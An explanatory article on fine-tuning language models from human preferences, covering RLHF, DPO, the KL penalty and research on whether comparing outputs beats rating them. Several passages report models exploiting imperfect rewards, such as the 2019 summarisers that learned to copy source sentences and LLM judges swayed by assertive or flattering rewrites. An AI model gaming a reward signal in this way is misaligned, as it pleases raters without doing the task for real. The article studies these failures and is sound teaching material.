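# Which tasks suit fine-tuning on human preferences

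## What does fine-tuning on preferences ask people to do?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model further on judgements of which of its outputs is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A fine-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gave only the name and the dates of his presidency.

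To get direct answers out of a pretrained model, developers need information about which outputs are good. It comes in four common forms.

### Four kinds of signal

Take one short prompt: "Summarise this passage from a novel in three sentences."

- A demonstration is an example output that a person writes for the model to imitate. Here someone reads the passage and writes the three sentences.
- An absolute rating is a score that a rater (a person who judges outputs) gives to one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7.
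- A pairwise comparison is a rater's judgement of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better.
- A verifiable reward is the result of a check, such as a unit test or an answer key, with nobody judging. For this prompt a program can count the sentences. It can't tell whether they are true to the story.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had people do this kind of work on short passages of fiction. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes, and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes. As a rough wage, we can use the £9 an hour, or about $12, that raters earned in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok. Together, these figures give the following costs, where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

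| Signal | Time for one passage | Cost at $12 an hour | Most it can convey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 2.5 min reading, 4 min writing | $1.30 | potentially thousands of bits |
| Absolute rating | 2.5 min reading, perhaps 1 min grading | $0.70 | 2.8 bits on a seven-point scale |
| Comparison | 2.5 min reading, 1.5 min comparing | $0.80, then $0.30 per further pair | under 1 bit |
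| Check | none, once someone has written the program | close to nothing | 1 bit (pass or fail) |

The one-minute grading time is a guess. The nearest measured price is $0.083 per label in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, but those labels were quick categorizations of single short comments, which are easier than grading a summary. Market prices for comparisons are higher than those in the table. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs from $1 to more than $10 in 2026, while a language model's verdict costs less than a cent. Longer outputs and better-paid raters would explain at least some of the gap between the market prices and the table's.

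A comparison takes much less time than a demonstration only if the rater makes several comparisons after reading the passage once. Three comparisons on the same passage take 7 minutes, slightly longer than one demonstration, and provide less than 3 bits of information, while a demonstration may provide thousands. On these figures, demonstrations seem to be a better use of the rater's time.

Comparisons have two advantages over demonstrations. Much of the information in a demonstration is one writer's choice of words, which the model learns to imitate, weaknesses included. In a comparison, a rater judges outputs that the model itself produced and marks one of them as something to move away from. The rater also doesn't need to be able to write a good answer. Ratings share these advantages and could in principle carry more information, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues dropped them in *Fine-Tuning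 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) after early experiments in which people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the form of preference-based fine-tuning that first fits a reward model to people's judgements and then trains the language model against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account, and describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, so that the model already gave recognisable answers before anyone compared them.

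RLHF proper begins with sampling outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the team sampled four to nine responses, mostly from the model trained on demonstrations.

Raters then ranked the responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, and the rater has to read the prompt only once. But the pairs overlap heavily, so 36 of them provide less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

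The next step is to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones raters would prefer. It is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it so that the outputs raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

The last step trains the policy, the language model being fine-tuned. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. This step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The team could then have raters compare outputs of the improved policy and repeat the process.

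Raters finish their work before the policy starts to change, unless someone collects a new batch of judgements. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, raters made 5,000 judgements and the reward model then scored 2 million outputs, 400 for each judgement. The reward model cannot learn from raters about anything they could not see.

### What a score means

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

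P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this method to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable. For each pair the loss is −log P(preferred output over rejected output), which is 0.69 when the model gives each output a 50% chance and approaches zero as the probability it gives the preferred output approaches 1.

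The formula makes assumptions about preferences that raters never agreed to. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, so the formula cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also implies that a rater's chance of error falls to zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

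More important for choosing tasks, the formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes from this that nobody should read a raw score as a measure of absolute quality.

Suppose the novel's passage describes a drowning, and both summaries name the wrong victim. The rater picks the better-written one. If most raters would do the same, the reward model learns a score gap of perhaps 1, the same gap it would learn if both summaries were accurate and one read better. The comparison doesn't record that both were wrong. Developers set the zero point of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. That average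 is over all prompts, so 0 isn't a pass mark for any particular one. To find out whether outputs were good enough, they separately asked raters to score each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts.

### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to raise the reward model's score will find outputs unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores are extrapolation. This is how over-optimisation happens: training against an imperfect score until the score still rises while true quality falls. To limit it, RLHF charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The quantity to maximise is

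average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's outputs, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution, and Zhao gives a short proof. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, leaves log(policy probability / reference probability) equal to reward / β plus a constant. Hence the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

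reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Say the reference model writes only three summaries of the passage.

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward | Policy at β = 5 | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dull | 70% | 0 | 65% | 40% | under 1% |
| Decent | 25% | 1 | 28% | 39% | 3% |
| Vivid | 5% | 2 | 7% | 21% | 97% |

At β = 5 the policy has barely changed, while at β = 0.2 it produces the vivid summary almost every time. That is a good result if the raters were right about the summary, but a bad one if the reward model overrated it.

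Training of this kind re-weights what the reference model can already write, because the reward multiplies the probability that model gives each output. At β = 1, an output with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14 points higher to become as likely as one that the reference model produces nearly every time. This is a reason to begin with demonstrations, which make good outputs more likely before raters start choosing among them. Actual training only approximates the formula. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a test with a known reward, and their policy was still well short of it after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

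*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the same solution to give the reward as β × log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels within a pair, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs as an ordinary classification problem. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and predicts 50% for every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with larger steps where the policy has the order wrong. Raters do the same job for DPO as for RLHF, and the two methods share an objective, but they can behave differently in practice because RLHF scores fresh outputs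 as the policy changes, while DPO uses only the pairs in its dataset.

### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

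Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later. Their raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The goal was "positive and happy" writing in one task and vivid description in another. After 5,000 choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Raters judged only the style, so the KL penalty also helped keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the trained model close to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried the method on summaries, with more awkward results.

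InstructGPT then extended RLHF from single tasks to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, from brainstorming to rewriting. Preference training has since become only one part of fine-tuning. Lambert describes current practice as a combination of training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He says preference training is mainly for style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify.

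### Three questions to put to any task

If people can produce good outputs at an acceptable price, demonstrations are available, and collecting preferences is worth the cost only if it improves the model beyond what imitation can achieve. Most adults can summarise a page of a novel, for example, but nobody could demonstrate a backflip for the simulated robot.

Preference-based fine-tuning depends most on people's ability to recognise the better of two outputs, which is separate from the ability to produce one. Someone who has never written a publishable story may still be able to pick the livelier of two paragraphs. But when two confident answers about drug interactions disagree, even a rater who writes decent prose may be unable to tell which is correct. Recognition also depends on the rater's working conditions, such as having the source text or enough time to read it.

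Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where random choice between two outputs would give 50%. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, against 25% by chance, although they had designed the task themselves. High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, since they may all be relying on the same shortcut. Low agreement can come from carelessness or from real differences of taste, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish the two. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap between the two scores is 0, just as it would be if nobody could see any difference.

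## When is comparing two answers easier than grading one?

How well raters agree depends partly on the question developers ask them. Two people who would rank a set of answers the same way can still give those answers very different marks. For example, two raters might both think one email declining an invitation is slightly better than another, but differ widely in the marks they give the two emails.

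| Rater | Better email | Worse email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 7 | 6 |
| Strict | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a strict rater would score two emails 4 and 3, and a lenient rater would score them 7 and 6. If each rater scores both emails, the better one comes out a point ahead. But in a project with thousands of outputs, each rater may see only one of the two. If the strict rater gets the better email and the lenient rater gets the worse one, the worse email wins by 6 to 4. If they swap, the better email wins by 7 to 3, which is four times the gap either rater would give. Either rater would get the order right by comparing the two emails, because that rater applies one standard to both.

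In general, a score is the sum of an output's quality, the rater's leniency and some noise. When two people score one output each, the difference in their leniency is added to the gap between the scores, whereas one person's leniency cancels out when they judge both outputs. Averaging over many raters also removes the effect of leniency, but slowly. In the example, the two ways of assigning the emails give gaps of −2 and 4, which average to the correct gap of 1.

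Subtracting each rater's average score is a simpler way to correct for differences between raters, but raters differ in more than their averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe two people using the same 100-point scale, one scoring between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. They argue that averaging scores across people is sound only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score each should get. In machine translation, a correct and an incorrect reference translation could set the ends of the scale, but nobody can supply the best possible story to do the same for story writing.

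Coarse scales also introduce rounding error. Suppose a rater judges quality more finely than a five-point scale allows and always rounds up. System X's stories are all worth exactly 3.0, so each gets a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. Y gets a higher average rating than X, 3.5 to 3, even though its stories are worse on average, at 2.6 to X's 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference this way when two systems are close in quality.

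A rater's standard can also drift during the work. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives this as one reason to compare items instead of scoring them. According to *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), people who score items one at a time tend to score them against items they heard earlier, not against a true scale. Such a score is already a comparison, but it leaves no record of the other item.

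### Turning choices into a scale

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone supplied the theory in 1927, with his law of comparative judgement. In the version that Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) use in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, every item has a fixed quality, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference between their qualities plus some normally distributed noise. The chance of choosing A is then

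P(A over B) = Φ((quality of A − quality of B) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The curve is very close to the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model. If A is ahead by half of σ, 69% of people choose it, and if A is ahead by σ, 84% do. Reading the formula backwards turns choices into distances: if 84% of people choose A, then A must be about one σ ahead. The result is a numerical scale, although no rater ever gave a number.

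Education researchers, including Alastair Pollitt, applied comparison to school essays, where marks from different examiners have to mean the same thing. Examiners decide which of two essays is better, and a statistical model places all the essays on one scale. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites Thurstone and Pollitt as evidence that people are more consistent, both with themselves and with one another, when they compare than when they grade.

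OpenAI had the same problem with text from language models. Ziegler and colleagues explain in a footnote why they gave up absolute ratings, and they add that comparisons were "almost as useful" in experiments on synthetic tasks. They give no figures, but other researchers have measured the difference.

### What the experiments found

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons to count how often each group got the order wrong.

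| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
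| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the figures show how often people contradicted one another. People did better by comparing than by scoring on all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by privately scoring each one, because then those who wrote down scores should have done at least as well.

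How much comparing helped varied widely by task. People who estimated distances in numbers did barely better than chance at ordering them, but those who compared distances directly were right 83% of the time. Many people seem to know which of two cities is further away without being able to estimate the mileage. Comparing the number of spelling mistakes still takes good spelling and some patience, so 40% of those answers were wrong. Comparing helped least with taglines, by 2 percentage points, which are the closest of the seven tasks to what a language model writes.

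The times also exaggerate how much faster comparing is, because each comparison covers two items, so the people who compared gave fewer answers. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, comparing two ages took 6.2 seconds and estimating one took 7.0. On the same assumption, comparing two taglines took about 50 seconds, while scoring one took about 34.

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) had the same people compare and rate short videos of an animated character that gestured while it spoke, judging how human-like its movements were. Each of the 100 people who passed the attention checks saw ten pairs of videos in each format, and the order of the formats varied between people. For comparisons, they chose the left video, the right video or "equal", and for ratings, they scored each video from 1 to 5. The reliability of an average over 12 people, where 1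 is perfect, was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. For a single person, agreement beyond chance was only 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings, so with either format a developer would need several people to judge each video.

When participants evaluated videos of generated gestures, comparing videos took 25 seconds per page and rating them took 31. Participants could play both videos at once only when comparing, which may explain some of the difference. Both formats led to the same conclusions about the models that generated the gestures, and participants showed no clear preference for either format.

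Expert judgements of art show the advantage of comparison more clearly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on five criteria, with five specialists for each category of painting. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings. Their rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

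Those rankings are not quite a fair test, since each expert made 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used each expert's ratings to work out a preferred painting in each pair. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared directly and on 29% when their preferences were worked out from ratings. The advantage of direct comparison was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colouring. This fits the idea of private scales, because experts have to decide more for themselves when a criterion is vague.

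In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. When their individual ratings were converted into comparisons, two people agreed on 85% of pairs on average. When people compared directly, agreement was 90% for two captions of the same image and 95% for captions of different images. Agreement reached 95% largely because many of those pairs were easy. Their average ratings in an existing dataset were 2.6 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the same-image pairs. Pairs in preference training are mostly hard, because both outputs usually come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues mention such similar pairs as a particular source of disagreement.

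Minni and colleagues found that comparing two captions was not clearly faster than rating one, because people had twice as much to read. Rating took 10.2 seconds and comparing took about 9.5. They contrast this with a study of paintings, in which rating took 27 seconds and comparing took 10. Comparing seems to save time when deciding takes longer than looking. With long chatbot answers, most of the work is reading, so comparing two may well take longer than rating one.

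Ratings from ordinary users can be especially unreliable. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. Users had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% gave a 5. An expert reviewed 50 of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Two researchers then compared 400 pairs of conversations and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their choices contradicted the users' ratings for about a third of pairs, including 45% of pairs whose ratings differed by one point and 16% of those whose ratings differed by four. But the researchers were trained and the customers weren't, so the study can't separate the effect of comparing from that of expertise.

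### One bit against 2.8

A rating on a seven-point scale can give up to 2.8 bits of information, and a choice between two answers can give up to 1. But some of the information in the rating is about the rater rather than the output.

When two outputs are nearly equal in quality, comparing them measures the gap better than rating them separately if raters differ enough in leniency. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in a person's impression of one output, and b the standard deviation of leniency between people. If two different people rate one output each, the difference between their ratings has a variance of 2s² + 2b². A person who compares both outputs perceives a difference with a variance of only 2s², but reports just its sign. Estimating a small gap from signs takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many judgements, so the effective variance is 1.57 × 2s². For the same amount of reading,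 comparisons therefore give the better estimate only when b is greater than about 0.76s.

The calculation assumes that people can report their impressions as accurate numbers, but Shah and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this. It also assumes that different people rate the two outputs. If one person rates both side by side, that person's leniency cancels out, as it does in a comparison, and the ratings also record the size of the difference. Broukhim and colleagues therefore put comparisons in the same category as scores people give while seeing another item, and treat scores for items seen alone as a separate kind of data.

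Shah and colleagues derive a more general condition. Suppose raters make n judgements of d items. With scores, the expected squared error per item is dσ_c²/n, where σ_c is the noise in one score. With comparisons, the error is also proportional to d/n and depends on σ_o, the noise in one comparison. More data therefore reduces both errors at the same rate, and comparisons give the smaller error if their noise is low enough. It is hard to tell from the theorem how low that is. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees a smaller error for comparisons only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and for scores only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy. Between these limits, it doesn't establish which method is better. The practical advice is to collect a few judgements of both kinds on items with known answers and measure the noise.

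Comparisons can also have too little noise to show how much better one answer is than another. If everyone chooses A over B, we know that A ranks higher but almost nothing about the size of the gap, which could be just large enough for everyone to notice or much larger.

Comparisons do not record how much better one answer is than another, but losing this information does not always matter. Minni and colleagues trained one model on average ratings of image captions and another on the same number of comparisons computed from those ratings. The two models ranked new captions almost equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.80 with the human ranking. Because the comparisons came from averaged ratings, this result shows only the effect of losing information, not how people judge when they compare captions directly.

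Comparing can take much more of the experts' time than rating. In the painting study, each expert spent roughly seven hours comparing and half an hour rating (about 108 and 7 hours in total). One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, gave a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations are against different rankings, but they suggest that adding raters can produce a stable ranking with less expert time than switching to comparisons. The experts also probably compared more pairs than they needed to. When Zhao and colleagues had a model judge every pair, rankings from random samples of the pairs stopped improving at sample sizes well below the number of pairs the experts judged.

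### Ties and circular choices

If two outputs are equally good and the form has no tie option, the rater has to pick one anyway. This does little harm when the choice is random, because the votes split evenly and the fitted gap is close to 0. With a tie option, raters don't have to guess, but their private standards affect the results again, because each rater decides how small a difference counts as a tie. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%.

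Developers can model ties as a third outcome. The Davidson model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, has an extra parameter ν for how readily people declare ties, and two equal outputs tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). Some researchers instead discard ties. Liang and colleagues dropped every pair their experts had marked "cannot tell" from their test data, which made the labels cleaner but left out the hardest cases.

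A rater can also choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random guessing would do this in a quarter of all triples. The painting experts did it in 0.1% to 4.5% of triples, so circular choices by one careful person seem rare.

A group's majority preferences can be circular even when each rater is consistent. Suppose answer A is the most accurate, B the friendliest and C the shortest. One rater ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score. Averaging ratings always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but the order may depend on which rater uses the widest range of marks.

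### Obvious differences and important ones

The share of raters who choose one answer over another measures how noticeable its advantage is, which may have little to do with how much the advantage matters. For example, suppose one reply to a medical question misspells the patient's name and another gives the wrong dose. Nearly every rater notices the misspelling, but few know enough to notice the wrong dose, so nearly all of them choose the reply with the wrong dose. The reward model then learns to score that reply much higher.

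Comparisons of whole systems have a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may prefer a system's outputs most of the time and still be right to reject it if it occasionally fails catastrophically. For example, a system that is slightly better in 95 cases out of 100 and dangerous in the other five wins 95% of its comparisons.

Winning a comparison doesn't show that an output is good, so Wolfert and colleagues recommend clearly labeled rating scales when researchers need to measure absolute quality. Zhao and colleagues combined ratings with comparisons. They chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, fixed them as anchors at scores of 2, 3 and 4, and used comparisons to order the rest. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale without the anchors and 0.16 points with them.

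### When comparing makes a bias worse

Comparing two outputs draws attention to their differences. If the outputs are equally good, the difference may be something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with LLM judges, language models that developers use in place of human raters. They had four open models choose between pairs of chatbot responses. Another model then rewrote the response each judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judges chose again.

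The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing and 9% when scoring each response from 1 to 7. The two larger judges, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did no better overall than the two with 3 billion. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well, which a program could check. When scoring, the judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to favour the response with the irrelevant feature.

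The first experiment may overstate the problem. There was no correct answer for most of those responses, and the model that rewrote them may have improved some, in which case the judge was right to switch. Scores may also resist irrelevant changes partly because they are too coarse to register any small change. When Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the writing style of ten documents, its comparisons had a correlation of 0.79 with their own ranking, while its scores out of ten had a correlation of 0.61. Comparing appears to make a judge more sensitive to differences in general, which is useful when the outputs differ mainly in the quality that matters but harmful when they differ mainly in something else.

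All of these judges were models, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often people would switch. But Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also favoured assertive answers. Before relying on comparisons, developers can check whether the preferred outputs are consistently longer or more confident than the rejected ones. They can also show each pair in both orders, as both teams did with their models, to guard against judges favouring whichever output comes first, which cannot happen when a judge sees only one.

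### Comparing is not the same as writing

Comparing and grading are two ways of asking people to judge answers, and knowing which is easier helps developers choose between collecting comparisons and ratings. Whether comparing is easier than writing an answer is a separate question, which matters for choosing between comparisons and demonstrations. The experiments above test only whether comparing is easier than grading. None of them had people write taglines or captions to see whether they could write them as well as judge them.

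Comparisons are most useful when choosing between two answers is easier than writing one and easier than grading one. Most people could not write a good sonnet and would struggle to grade one out of seven, but many could say which of two they liked better. Neither condition always holds. Anyone who knows the capital of Australia can write "Canberra" faster than they can read two answers and choose between them. A teacher marking a sum doesn't need to see a second pupil's answer, because everyone agrees on what counts as correct.

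## Why does summarisation suit human comparison?

Summaries of short texts suit human comparison because someone who has just read a text can often tell which of two summaries leaves out more of it.

Summarisation suits human comparison partly because the texts are short. A rater can keep two summaries in mind at once, and can read the whole source and check both against it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words (a token is a word or part of a word), and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

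A post also has no single correct summary, and nobody could write an answer key that covered every acceptable one. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach. A good summary might mention the bicycles or leave them out to make room for his nerves.

Automatic scores don't solve this problem. The usual one is ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. If the reference is "the dog bit the man", then "the man bit the dog" gets a perfect score on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, even though a person would see the mistake immediately.

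Judging a summary also takes less skill than writing one, though the difference is smaller than for a sonnet because most adults can summarise a Reddit post. Fitting everything important into 40 words is harder, and a rater can notice that a summary has left out the poster's question without knowing how to fit it in.

### The first attempt produced copies

None of these features guarantees that raters will do the job well. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried summarisation with Reddit posts and with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Reddit posts came with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that the posters had added, and the articles came with the sites' own highlights. Raters picked the best of four summaries of each text. After 60,000 choices for each collection, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84%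 of news articles.

The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models copied selectively. For example, the Reddit model's summaries began with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". GPT-2 also skipped greetings before any training on preferences, so the model may not have learned to do so from the raters.

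Copying won partly because it kept summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for statements that the source didn't support.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with no fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate, then on raters' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
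| Trained on raters' choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences. Raters had instructions to penalise information that wasn't in the text, and none against copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and those summaries were usually accurate, so raters picked them and training made copying more common.

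Raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters saved time by mainly looking for copied sentences. A rater can check in seconds whether a sentence appears in the source, but has to read the source properly to check a paraphrase.

Agreement figures also suggest that raters applied a different standard from the researchers. For Reddit summaries, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time. The paper's main text gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 46%, but a table in the appendix gives it as 38% and lists 46% as the agreement between two raters. Either way, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

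The researchers didn't catch the problem in time because they collected judgements continuously while the model trained. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, mixed in test questions on which its trusted raters agreed and removed people who did badly on them. But by the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices could already have been used to train the reward model.

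### Teaching raters the task

For the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues, who included most of the 2019 team, collected judgements in large batches and worked much more closely with the raters. According to OpenAI, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. This removed the direct financial reward for rushing.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early raters. They wrote instructions that defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to someone who can't read it. New raters did a paid trial on a shared set of posts, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

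During the main work, raters read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could spot raters whose judgments were drifting from the rest. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

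When choosing between two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed among themselves, which they hadn't done before. The margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that raters understood the task better than the researchers who designed it. The percentages also aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when raters chose among four summaries.

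Training raters seems to have changed what they liked. In 2019, raters preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time. In 2020, trained raters gave such copied summaries poor marks. The two teams filtered the posts differently, which may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from hard choices. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions asked for both coverage and accuracy, so raters could reasonably choose either.

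Asking more raters increased agreement with the researchers, which wouldn't happen if all disagreements were even splits like that. The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. This is close to what we'd expect if everyone were making independent mistakes about a real difference. If each rater and each researcher picks the better summary 83% of the time, one rater agrees with a researcher 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters does so 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues still collected one judgement for most pairs, to cover more pairs.

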